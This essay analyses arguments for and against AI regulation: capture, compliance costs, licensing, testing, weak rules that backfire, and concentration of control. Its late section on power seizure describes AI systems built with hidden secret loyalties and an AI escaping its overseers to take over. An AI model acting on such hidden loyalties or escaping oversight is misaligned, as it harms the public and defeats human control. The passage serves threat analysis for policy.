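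Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. Nobody has shown that these gaps would have led to any harm, but the legislators' attempt to describe the most capable models was out of date almost as soon as they had voted on it.

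### How compliance can displace safety work

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), uses short stories to describe several ways that rules could go wrong. 1a3orn calls the stories archetypes more than predictions. In one, Alice works on an AI company's safety team. A fictional federal agency will not approve the company's new model because it is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads. Alice is much more worried about capabilities that nobody has explored. But Congress passed the agency's rules before a recent technical advance, and everyone involved knows that the rules are out of date. Her manager tells her that she will lose her job unless she works only on the recognition problem.

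If required checks take up a fraction *d* of a safety team's time and find nothing useful, the company must enlarge the team by *d*/(1 − *d*) to do as much useful work as before. Checks that take 40% of the time would require a team two-thirds larger. A law could lead companies to hire that many people, and some of the checks might be useful, so the law could either increase or reduce useful safety work. 1a3orn expects the waste to be common, and cites the committees that must approve research on human subjects as a precedent.

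The company in the story also deserves some of the blame. Alice and a colleague have spent a combined three months on her concern without finding anything, and her manager's boss has been losing patience for weeks. Without the agency, the company might have launched the model earlier. The law made things worse only if the company would otherwise have let Alice continue.

In another of the stories, two researchers want computing power for a harmless interpretability experiment, and the agency refuses them while approving enormous requests from large AI companies and defence contractors. Officials wrote the forms with those applicants in mind and have dealt with them for years. One of the researchers protests that the agency exists to reduce the risk of extinction. The other replies that it has procedures instead of goals because a coalition with incompatible aims created it. This can happen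 even if nobody in the agency is corrupt or mistaken about which experiment is safer. 1a3orn's real example is the National Environmental Policy Act, under which oil and gas projects have exemptions that many similar renewable projects lack.

The other stories are about monopoly and about research moving abroad, which are separate arguments.

### The public-choice case

Public choice economics assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests, as people do in markets. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) applies this assumption to AI. Most of the people a global catastrophe would harm live outside any given country or have not been born, so they cannot vote in that country's next election. Its government therefore gains little by protecting them. It gains more from military AI and from protecting well-organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, which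 notice when it helps them. Tabarrok expects regulation to spare the most dangerous uses of AI and burden the beneficial ones.

One of Tabarrok's examples is a 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok also compares AI with nuclear technology, where governments strictly regulated civilian power while building enough weapons to threaten everyone.

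The nuclear comparison doesn't help the case for leaving companies alone, because governments would have built the weapons whether or not they regulated power stations. A commenter on the essay asked how the absence of regulation would keep governments from working on AI. Tabarrok's account of politics is also out of date. He wrote that no government was seriously considering rules against misalignment, in which AI systems act against human interests of their own accord. The Sanders–Casar bill is aimed at that danger. The bill's poor prospects fit his theory that politicians gain nothing by caring about misalignment, but the theory doesn't easily explain why they proposed it.

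Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known reply, in the comments under Tabarrok's essay. He agreed that regulation often goes wrong or comes under the control of those it regulates, and said he had at times thought this the most likely outcome. But he thought a world with no AGI regulation was in even more danger. He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Surgery often goes badly, but that alone is no reason to refuse it. He did not want more regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project, and publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals. At most, he wanted a single AGI project under the United Nations.

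Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that firms are short-sighted too, and care about their profit in the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that asset prices make owners consider the future. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has no comparable asset to sell.

This is a good answer about time, but the larger problem is that most of a catastrophe's victims are not shareholders. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can add $50 billion to its value through a project with a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $500 trillion of damage to everybody else. The shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion, so the share price should rise if the project goes ahead. The share price does not reflect everybody else's expected loss, which is $5 trillion. Tabarrok accepts that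 firms' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but doubts that governments will improve them. cousin_it objects that democracy would be pointless if representatives served only themselves, and that voters do get them to act on interests that extend beyond a single term.

### Ngo's worry about strong regulation

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had a more serious objection to Kokotajlo's reply. Some people put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 80%. Ngo thought the regulation they would consider sufficient had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at aligning AI with human aims. He did not know how large that chance was.

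Suppose a strong form of regulation halves the existing risk but adds 10 percentage points of new risk. Someone who puts the existing risk at 80% expects the total to fall to 50%, and someone who puts it at 10% expects the total to rise to 15%. They can agree about what the regulation would do and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Ngo, borrowing from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, advised people who think everything is doomed to try not to mess anything up, since their best hope is that they are wrong.

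Kokotajlo asked which seriously proposed rules carried such a risk. A state monopoly on advanced AI could plausibly end in tyranny, but it is hard to see how a duty to publish test results could. AI may also make tyranny more likely even if regulators do nothing. Wei Dai, another participant, said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism and supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent its return. Ngo's worry is therefore a reason to fear particular kinds of regulation. It supports the strong openness thesis only if governments that gain mild powers over AI usually go on to gain extreme ones.

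### How a regulator of models could drift

In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, describes how a regulator's mild powers might grow. His example is the Frontier Model Division, an agency that one version of SB 1047 would have created to guard against catastrophes. Ball assumes that within 10 to 20 years AI will threaten the income of politically powerful groups, such as doctors, lawyers or teachers, and that those groups can pressure regulators.

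Suppose that no catastrophe seems imminent. The agency's staff have safety certificates to file and need to show that they are useful. Meanwhile, parents start to teach their children at home with AI, public schools close, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The AI tutors run on the general models that the agency oversees. The agency has no authority over education, but it does have the companies' certificates, which give "reasonable" assurance of safety, and experts disagree about what is reasonable. Staff can therefore write a stern letter, demand records or support a lawsuit. Grateful legislators then give the agency more staff and wider powers. Under the draft Ball was reading, the agency could also lower the compute threshold at will for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. Ball saw nothing to stop it from setting a special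 threshold for education or legal services.

Officials end up using a power over models to police how people use them. Ball's main complaint is that they would block beneficial uses, which is a drawback but not in itself a loss of safety. His argument supports the openness thesis only to the extent that the agency neglects catastrophic risks while acting against uses such as tutoring, or obstructs uses of AI that would have prevented harm, both of which are plausible.

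A reader of Ball's essay replied that if an AI scandal breaks when no agency exists, politicians will still write a law in the middle of the panic, and that this law will probably be broader than SB 1047 and subject to all the same pressures. On that view, modest regulation now would partly protect against worse regulation later. Ball's prediction has never been properly tested, because the governor vetoed the bill.

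Fixing one of the two problems can make the other worse. A regulator that knows little needs flexible rules so that it can correct mistakes as it learns, but lobbyists can exploit that flexibility, so a regulator under political pressure needs rigid rules. Kokotajlo liked the idea of a pause partly because he thought more nuanced proposals, though better on paper, were easier to corrupt.

### Reporting duties and published safety plans

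Several kinds of rule require officials to know less in advance. The mildest is a duty to report. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models regularly tell it about their safety tests and how they protect their model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate the burden at one email every few months from each of about five companies. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Reporting addresses the claim that officials are ignorant, and it forbids no designs. But officials can still ignore or misuse what they learn, and they need some kind of audit to tell whether a report is true. If companies must also publish the information, journalists and rival researchers can see when an agency has ignored a warning, which partly addresses the problem of officials' incentives.

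California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, defended the version of the RAISE bill that the New York legislature had just passed. That version covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. They had to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" precautions against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general could sue violators for $10 million to $30 million.

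Because the companies choose the precautions, legislators do not have to know which ones work. Critics objected that the terms were vague, that the state had too few resources to enforce them, and that the penalties were too small for large firms and too large for small ones. Salib replied that these objections would apply to any law. If so, they cannot help anyone choose between rules, although a consistent advocate of an open design space might accept that and oppose every rule.

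The state laws do little about a company that writes a weak plan and follows it. Winter and Bullock note that the laws mostly require the kind of documents that developers were already publishing voluntarily. A vague word such as "unreasonable" also gives a politically ambitious attorney general the same opportunity for abuse that Ball feared. But the bill capped the penalties and forbade private lawsuits, which would have limited the damage from any abuse.

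### Capability tests before release

Testing lets regulators measure the risks of a particular system instead of guessing them from its type. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If officials may only block the release of a model that fails, the rule restricts release, and developers may still build any system they like.

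This is a strong answer to the complaint that regulators will forbid whole families of harmless systems, but a weaker one to the complaint that they will miss dangerous systems, since testers look for dangers they have already thought of. Alice's agency tested for the wrong thing. Testing before release also comes too late to prevent any harm that a model does inside the company during or after training.

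Tests can also change what developers want to know. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law applies only to models with dangerous capabilities, a developer can avoid the law by not looking for those capabilities. The public still gets most of its knowledge of such capabilities from developers, so this could leave everyone knowing less. Requiring developers to test every model above a certain size or cost would avoid the problem, but officials would then have to choose the threshold.

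### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies. In their example, it covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They compare this with banking, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the whole institution. They contrast it with medicines, which change slowly enough for regulators to approve them one at a time.

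Much of this argument concerns how hard it is to count training computation. Developers often train models on text that other models have generated, and a law would have to settle whether the computation used to generate that text counts. It would also have to settle how to count runs that fail and restart from an earlier point. A company might use a large model to find a more efficient architecture, then use that architecture to train a small model below the threshold. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies could adjust their methods to stay just below the threshold. Annual spending is easier to measure and changes less from year to year.

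Supervising a company also covers dangers that are not properties of any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than a single model large enough to exceed a compute threshold.

Entity-based regulation therefore answers the claim that officials cannot tell which designs are dangerous, because officials no longer need to decide that before the law applies. They must still judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. The law would also miss a developer that spent much less than $1 billion to build something dangerous. Because it covers only the biggest companies, they could not easily use it to burden small competitors, but an agency that deals with the same five or ten firms year after year may come to share their views. Ball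 and Ramakrishnan leave open what the companies should have to do, and some possible requirements would amount to design restrictions.

### Research exemptions and expiry dates

A research exemption would let people study systems that they may not otherwise build or sell. This would make a mistaken ban easier to discover, since someone could show that a forbidden design was safe. Whether it helps with incentives depends on who decides what counts as research. The two researchers whom 1a3orn imagines would gain nothing from an exemption that needed the same agency's approval. An exemption that applied automatically to all small experiments would remove the agency's discretion, but it would leave out any safety research that needs a large model. If large experiments were exempt because they were for safety, companies would describe ordinary development as safety work.

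An expiry date makes a law lapse after a fixed time unless legislators renew it, which limits how long a rule made in ignorance can survive. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete, but it stayed on the books. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023. When Congress passes so few, many good rules would lapse along with the bad ones. Each renewal would also give lobbyists another chance to weaken a rule that was working, so expiry dates work better against ignorance than against capture.

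### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock combine many of these measures in a strategy they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They would collect information, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard their model weights and hire many more experts. Some rules could take effect only after a specified trigger, such as a test that revealed a dangerous capability. Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost unlimited money on this, because even a small improvement in how society handles a technology as important as the industrial revolution would be worth the cost.

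They agree with opponents of regulation that governments have been terrible at predicting technology and that rules tend to outlive the reasons for them. But they reject the conclusion that governments should never restrict anything, and offer nuclear weapons as a counterexample. However badly governments have regulated nuclear power, hardly anyone believes that private individuals should be free to buy warheads. If an AI system became as important militarily, governments would intervene whatever anyone had argued beforehand, and an unprepared government would probably do so clumsily.

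They also consider the objection that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that gathering information and hiring experts are not easily abused. This is reasonable for the measures they list, but it does not address Ball's argument, in which elected politicians themselves divert the agency from its purpose. They want an agency to define and update the term "frontier model". That would prevent another failure like SB 1047's cost threshold, but it is close to the power over fine-tuned models that alarmed Ball.

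Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because governments could abuse them. They describe a dispute in which the US government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for positions it had taken in contract negotiations. A government might need the same powers in a real emergency, and Winter and Bullock admit they have no solution that would allow this use while preventing abuse.

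Radical optionality is mainly a way to raise *k*, the probability that a regulator knows what is unsafe, and has little effect on *w*. It also relies on governments recognizing when to act and acting in time, which becomes harder the faster AI improves.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Rules that require little of regulators can still do harm if they apply to the wrong firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game-theoretic model. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI system and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular market and can make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

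In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety and the firms split it equally. Each firm receives half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it adds, so it stops after adding 0.25, when more safety would cost it more than the extra revenue it would receive. The generalist brings the system to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5.

Now suppose that a regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The product was already safer than that, but the generalist can now add no safety and leave all of it to the specialist. The specialist just about breaks even by raising safety from 0 to 0.49, so it goes ahead. The table gives the results, with the firms' shares held equal throughout.

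| Minimum safety required | Safety after the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the generalist, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum reduces safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also find the effect in simulations where firms invest in both performance and safety.

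Strong requirements on both firms double the safety of the product and make both firms richer. The firms could not have reached this result without the law. Once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised, and the generalist would have known that. The law makes the promise credible, so rational firms may ask for regulation that also makes the public safer.

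These results are relevant to the idea that governments should regulate only how people use AI. A weak rule on those who adapt and deploy AI models can lead the companies that build them to do less to make them safe. A minimum standard for the builders, which rules out the least safe designs, prevents this. However, the analysis assumes that neither of the complaints against regulators applies. Its regulator can measure safety exactly, enforces the rule perfectly and has no interests of its own. The analysis can therefore show where a competent and honest regulator should set a rule, but not whether real regulators will set it there.

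Political compromise might well produce a rule that backfires. Londono (2026) observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the new Congress wants to regulate AI, but any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Londono sees an opportunity for modest rules. But a compromise that set a low standard for the businesses that deploy AI and none for the laboratories could be worse than no law.

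### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed a much stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. These two powers are design restrictions. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

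*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes Amodei's plan as a request that the government impose his own rules on every frontier company. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks had already attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather rely on product liability than on official approval.

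Anthropic has something to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Unlike Sacks, Karpf wants regulation but objects to letting the industry design it. But a motive is weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology could have the same one. Showing that Anthropic would profit from the rules would not prove them bad either, since good rules make everyone richer in the model of Laufer and colleagues.

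Evidence helps distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one only if one kind is more likely to produce it than the other. Suppose that 90% of sincere companies and 80% of cynical ones would publish an essay like Amodei's. Someone who began at even odds should then put the chance of sincerity at only 53% after reading the essay. Suppose also that half of sincere companies but only a tenth of cynical ones would keep supporting a law after officials had used it to stop their own training run. Seeing the company do so should raise the estimate from 53% to about 85%.

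The details of a proposal are more informative than the fact that a company made it. A company seeking protection would probably ask for pre-emption, a federal law that stops states from passing their own, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei asks for neither. He writes that a federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). OpenAI's plan of June 2026 looks more suspicious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the plan specified pre-emption in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessors on which the rest of it depended.

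Rules also differ in which companies they slow down. A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, burdens a small company more than it burdens Anthropic. A speed limit on the most advanced systems slows the leader first and lets its rivals catch up. If Anthropic lobbied hard for audits and let the speed limit drop out of the bill, that would support Sacks's argument. His complaint about the threshold suggests another check. Training becomes cheaper and more efficient every year, so a threshold fixed at 10^25 operations would apply to smaller and smaller companies. Anthropic could show good faith by backing a threshold based on spending, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion, or one that rises over time.

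Amodei offers Anthropic's own conduct as evidence. He says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and it has begun to work with outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for a law. Such steps are good evidence if they leave the company worse off. But Amodei also explains that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, so some of these steps may have benefited the company overall. Mowshowitz, who agrees with him about states and liability, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes does not.

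Sincere intentions at the start would not prevent regulatory capture later. Ball's imaginary agency had honest founders, and Kokotajlo feared a "selective pause" that spared the big companies that most needed to stop. If Congress passes something like Amodei's plan, the best evidence of capture will be in the agency's records of how often it delays one of the largest developers, how long newcomers wait for a decision compared with established firms, and how many of its senior officials go on to work for the companies they supervised.

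## The argument that restriction concentrates control

Rules can favour large companies even when officials are honest, because large companies can comply more easily. Many opponents of licensing consider this its greatest danger. They fear that a government trying to keep AI from people who would misuse it will leave it under the control of a very small group, who will then have more power than anyone should.

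The argument has four premises. The first is that restrictions burden small developers more than large ones. The second is that as small developers give up, fewer organisations control advanced AI. The third is that control by a few is more dangerous than control by many. The fourth is that control would be spread more widely if regulators could not restrict which systems may be built. Someone can accept the first three and still reject the conclusion, because just as few organisations might control AI without restrictions.

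### What compliance costs a small developer

If a rule cost every AI developer $2 million a year for lawyers, auditors and documents, a start-up with a budget of $5 million would spend 40% of it on compliance, while one with a budget of $10 billion would spend 0.02%. The table compares this rule with one that exempts developers with budgets below $100 million and one that costs each developer 1% of its spending above $100 million.

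| Annual budget | Everyone pays $2 million | Exemption below $100 million | 1% of spending above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| $100 million | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| $200 million | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.99% |

The exemption spares the start-up the cost of compliance, but a company that grows from $99 million to $100 million has to find $2 million for compliance, twice the amount by which it grew. It may therefore prefer to stay small or sell itself to a bigger firm. The graduated charge avoids this sudden jump and falls mostly on the largest companies. Few real duties increase with size in this way, though, since a safety plan takes much the same work whether a company is large or very large.

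Delay also costs money. If a licence takes 90 days, the start-up spends about $1.2 million of its $5 million while it waits, and it may have no other product to sell.

Whether a rule burdens small developers therefore depends mostly on whom it covers. Both the RAISE bill that Salib defended and the proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan apply only to companies that spend far more than this start-up, so it would pay nothing under either.

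Evidence from another industry suggests that exemptions may not be enough. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors in the short run, and the vendors' market became about 17% more concentrated. The websites mostly dropped small vendors, while Google and Facebook gained relative share. Customers worried about their own legal risk moved to suppliers they thought safe. Customers of AI companies might do the same, and an exemption for small developers would not stop them. It might even encourage them if they came to see exempt developers as unchecked.

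Many small companies can close without much changing who controls advanced AI. In a hypothetical market, four large developers have 24% each and 40 small ones have 0.1% each. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the results. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be equally concentrated, which here is about 4.3. If all 40 small developers, about nine-tenths of the total, close and the large ones divide their customers equally, the number falls only to 4.

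The small companies matter more as future rivals. One of the 40 might have become the fifth large developer, though nobody can tell which. If so, a rule that drives small firms out of business would keep the number of large developers at four for longer. 1a3orn, who wrote the stories about Alice and the fictional agency, also fears that the wrong companies would survive, because regulation would tend to increase the power of those that push capabilities forward hardest.

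### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gives the fullest version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

Howard starts from the fact that these models are general-purpose. Nobody can guarantee that people will never use a computer or a pen to do harm, and he thinks the same is true of a model that can attempt nearly any task. If a regulator demands such a guarantee, the developer's only option is to keep the model to itself and give the public access through a narrow, controlled service, as ChatGPT was for GPT-4.

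People with full access to the model have a great advantage over people who can only use the service. They can train it further, study and change its weights, and use it to build a better model, so their lead tends to grow. Anyone who wants to compete with them for money or power needs the same access, and Howard describes two ways to get it. Governments and large companies can train their own model, which he thought would cost about $100 million in 2023. Others can steal one through blackmail, bribery or deception, since weights are easy to copy.

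Howard argues that restricting which AI systems may be built would constrain everyone except the very rich and the unscrupulous. He expects these people to become more powerful than any state. He argues that such differences in power have historically led to violence or the subjection of whole societies, and that surveillance by AI might make this one impossible to reverse. He would instead regulate high-risk uses, require organisations to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect the infrastructure itself, such as laboratory machines that print DNA.

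The argument applies best to a regulator who insists on proof that a model can never do harm. Aguirre does want guarantees of safety for AGI, but most rules that legislators have recently passed or considered demand less. The RAISE bill asked for "appropriate" precautions against disasters of a certain size, and a developer of an open-weight model might be able to show that its model could not cause one.

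Howard's claim that restriction concentrates control is also in tension with his account of who would have the models. He holds that governments cannot stop weights from spreading, and he counts among the "haves" anyone who downloads stolen weights from a hidden website. If so many people can get the weights, control is not very concentrated. Both claims can hold only if stolen weights are easy enough for criminals and governments to get but too hard or too risky for ordinary researchers and firms. That is possible, since a university cannot openly work with stolen weights, but then restriction would concentrate legal access more than actual access.

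Two of Howard's supporting claims are weaker now than when he made them. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Many models now act on tasks during reinforcement learning, so development already includes a kind of use. He also argued that there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sums up the pace since then as chatbots in 2024 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2026. Fast progress weakens Howard's advice to wait but makes his worry about power more urgent. He said himself that if AI reached a limit, licensing would only spoil a valuable market.

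### How long a licence could hold

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, also argued that licensing would fail. Malicious developers can ignore a licence requirement, they wrote, so to enforce one a government would have to monitor data centres. Monitoring becomes harder as training becomes cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44.

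Kapoor and Narayanan's example from 2023 was Falcon, then one of the best open language models. Its training used 384 graphics processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At rental prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per processor-hour, this would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less.

They conclude that a licence for the most powerful models would gain a few years at most. A 44-fold fall in seven years works out to a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in eight and a half years. At the faster rate Aguirre cites, a factor of 2.5 a year, it would take five years. Supporters of licensing might be happy with five years if people used them to prepare.

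Kapoor and Narayanan also list five risks that get worse when only a handful of companies can build the best models. Thousands of applications would share the same security flaws. If one model rated a job applicant poorly, every employer that used it might reject that applicant. Those companies would decide what people may say to their AI systems, and the views expressed in the systems' answers could influence users' opinions. The companies would also gain still more influence over the regulator.

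Of these, the shared flaw is the most obvious safety problem. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If 1,000 applications use one model, there is a 5% chance that they all fail together. If they are split evenly among ten unrelated models, there is a 40% chance that at least one group fails, but practically no chance that they all do. The average number of failures is 50 in both cases. Variety makes society safer if everything failing at once is much worse than several smaller failures, as it would be if hospitals or power grids could no longer cover for each other.

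The case against licensing has the same tension as Howard's, because a licence that nobody can enforce will not keep the technology in a few hands for long. The complaints that licensing is unenforceable and that it concentrates control can both be true only while the licence holds back honest competitors and training still costs too much for most dishonest ones.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

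A small group that tries to seize a country normally needs many other people, such as soldiers and officials, to carry out its orders. Coups and dictatorships have often failed because those people refused. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work.

In a 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state or of a company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to that person and will obey illegal orders. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and it might remain hidden until the systems were running an army. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, while everyone who might resist had only weaker systems.

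The number of developers affects each of these dangers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, compares a single project to build AGI with several. Rival developers have the skill to find hidden loyalties in each other's systems and a reason to expose them. They also have to sell good systems to the public to keep up with each other, which leaves the public better able to resist. A single project could keep its best system to itself without losing customers.

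More developers also mean more people who might try something. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of attempting to seize power, and a lone developer would succeed 80% of the time. With one developer the chance of a successful coup is 4%. With five, the result depends on how well they restrain each other:

| Developers | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that some attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
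| 1 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 30% | 7.3% |

Dispersal reduces the danger here only if rivals cut an attempt's chance of success from 80% to less than about 16%. That seems plausible when rivals have similar systems and somebody is watching for attempts, but much less so if the first developer to pull ahead stays ahead. The calculation also covers only attempts to seize power. Having more holders does not help against an attack that nobody can block, and it adds people who might carry one out.

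Concentration could also make it easier for an AI system to take control by itself. Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, lists this among the ways the AI safety movement could do great harm, though he told his audience to take his more provocative claims at about 80% of their strength. If a government has already put the economy and the army under one system, that system only has to escape its overseers. If there were several systems with different owners, a system trying to take control would have to defeat or win over the others. The others might not resist if they were all copies of the same model, because they could share the same fault.

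Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence," not even safety-conscious laboratories or a well-behaved AI. He compares present fears with American campaigns against Soviet spies in the 1950s and against terrorists after 2001. The spies and terrorists were real, but he thinks Americans later saw that the loss of liberty had not been worth it. His argument is about liberty as much as safety, and the comparison works only if the danger from AI is similar in size to those earlier threats, from which the United States could recover.

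### One state project or several licensed companies

People who want to restrict advanced AI disagree about who should be allowed to build it. Some would put all the work into one national project, and others would license several companies. Davidson and Hadshar think a single Western project would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain.

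A single project would end the race between Western companies. It might guard its model weights better because it could use the government's security services. But China might respond by speeding up or by trying harder to steal the weights, so the project could make the international race worse. Combining all the computing power would make the project faster, while bureaucracy and the lack of competition would make it slower. Forethought does not find a clear overall effect on the race with China or on the risk of theft.

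Designers of a single project could try to limit its power, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such limits would last. A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly that sells them because of a policy can stop if the policy changes, and it may become strong enough to change the policy itself.

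State control of AI seems to pose a greater risk of a coup than company control. A state already has soldiers, police and prisons. The main restraint on its leaders is that they depend on other people, and AI could end that dependence. A company's chief executive would start with none of these forces, and the government could arrest the executive. A few licensed companies could also expose each other's misconduct, as long as they did not collude.

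Even so, licensing might gradually lead to state control. A company that needs a licence every year will find it hard to refuse a president who wants a special version of its model. Howard predicts that the licensing board would become perhaps the most powerful group in the world. How much control the state gains depends on ordinary legal details, such as whether officials must give reasons for refusing a licence and whether a company can keep operating while it appeals to a court.

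Davidson and Hadshar use "centralisation" only for a world in which a single project trains the most advanced models. They do not count rules about safety or new training runs as centralisation, and they think a good version of a world with several projects would include such rules. Their worry about concentration therefore supports having several developers, and a regulator could deliberately keep several in business. It does not support the strong openness thesis, which holds that regulators may not close any part of the design space.

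### Who could afford to build without restrictions

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that control would spread if regulators did not restrict designs. Even without legal restrictions, the cost of computing keeps most people from building a frontier model. The largest technology companies, including Amazon and Alphabet, each planned more than $100 billion of capital spending for 2026. Although that spending covers much besides training AI, the $100 million that Howard thought would put a newcomer at the frontier in 2023 is less than a thousandth of what each of them planned to spend.

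Compliance costs are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If a newcomer needs $100 million for a training run and $2 million for compliance, abolishing the rule cuts the cost of entry by about 2%. A start-up with $5 million would be legally free to build a frontier model but still could not afford to.

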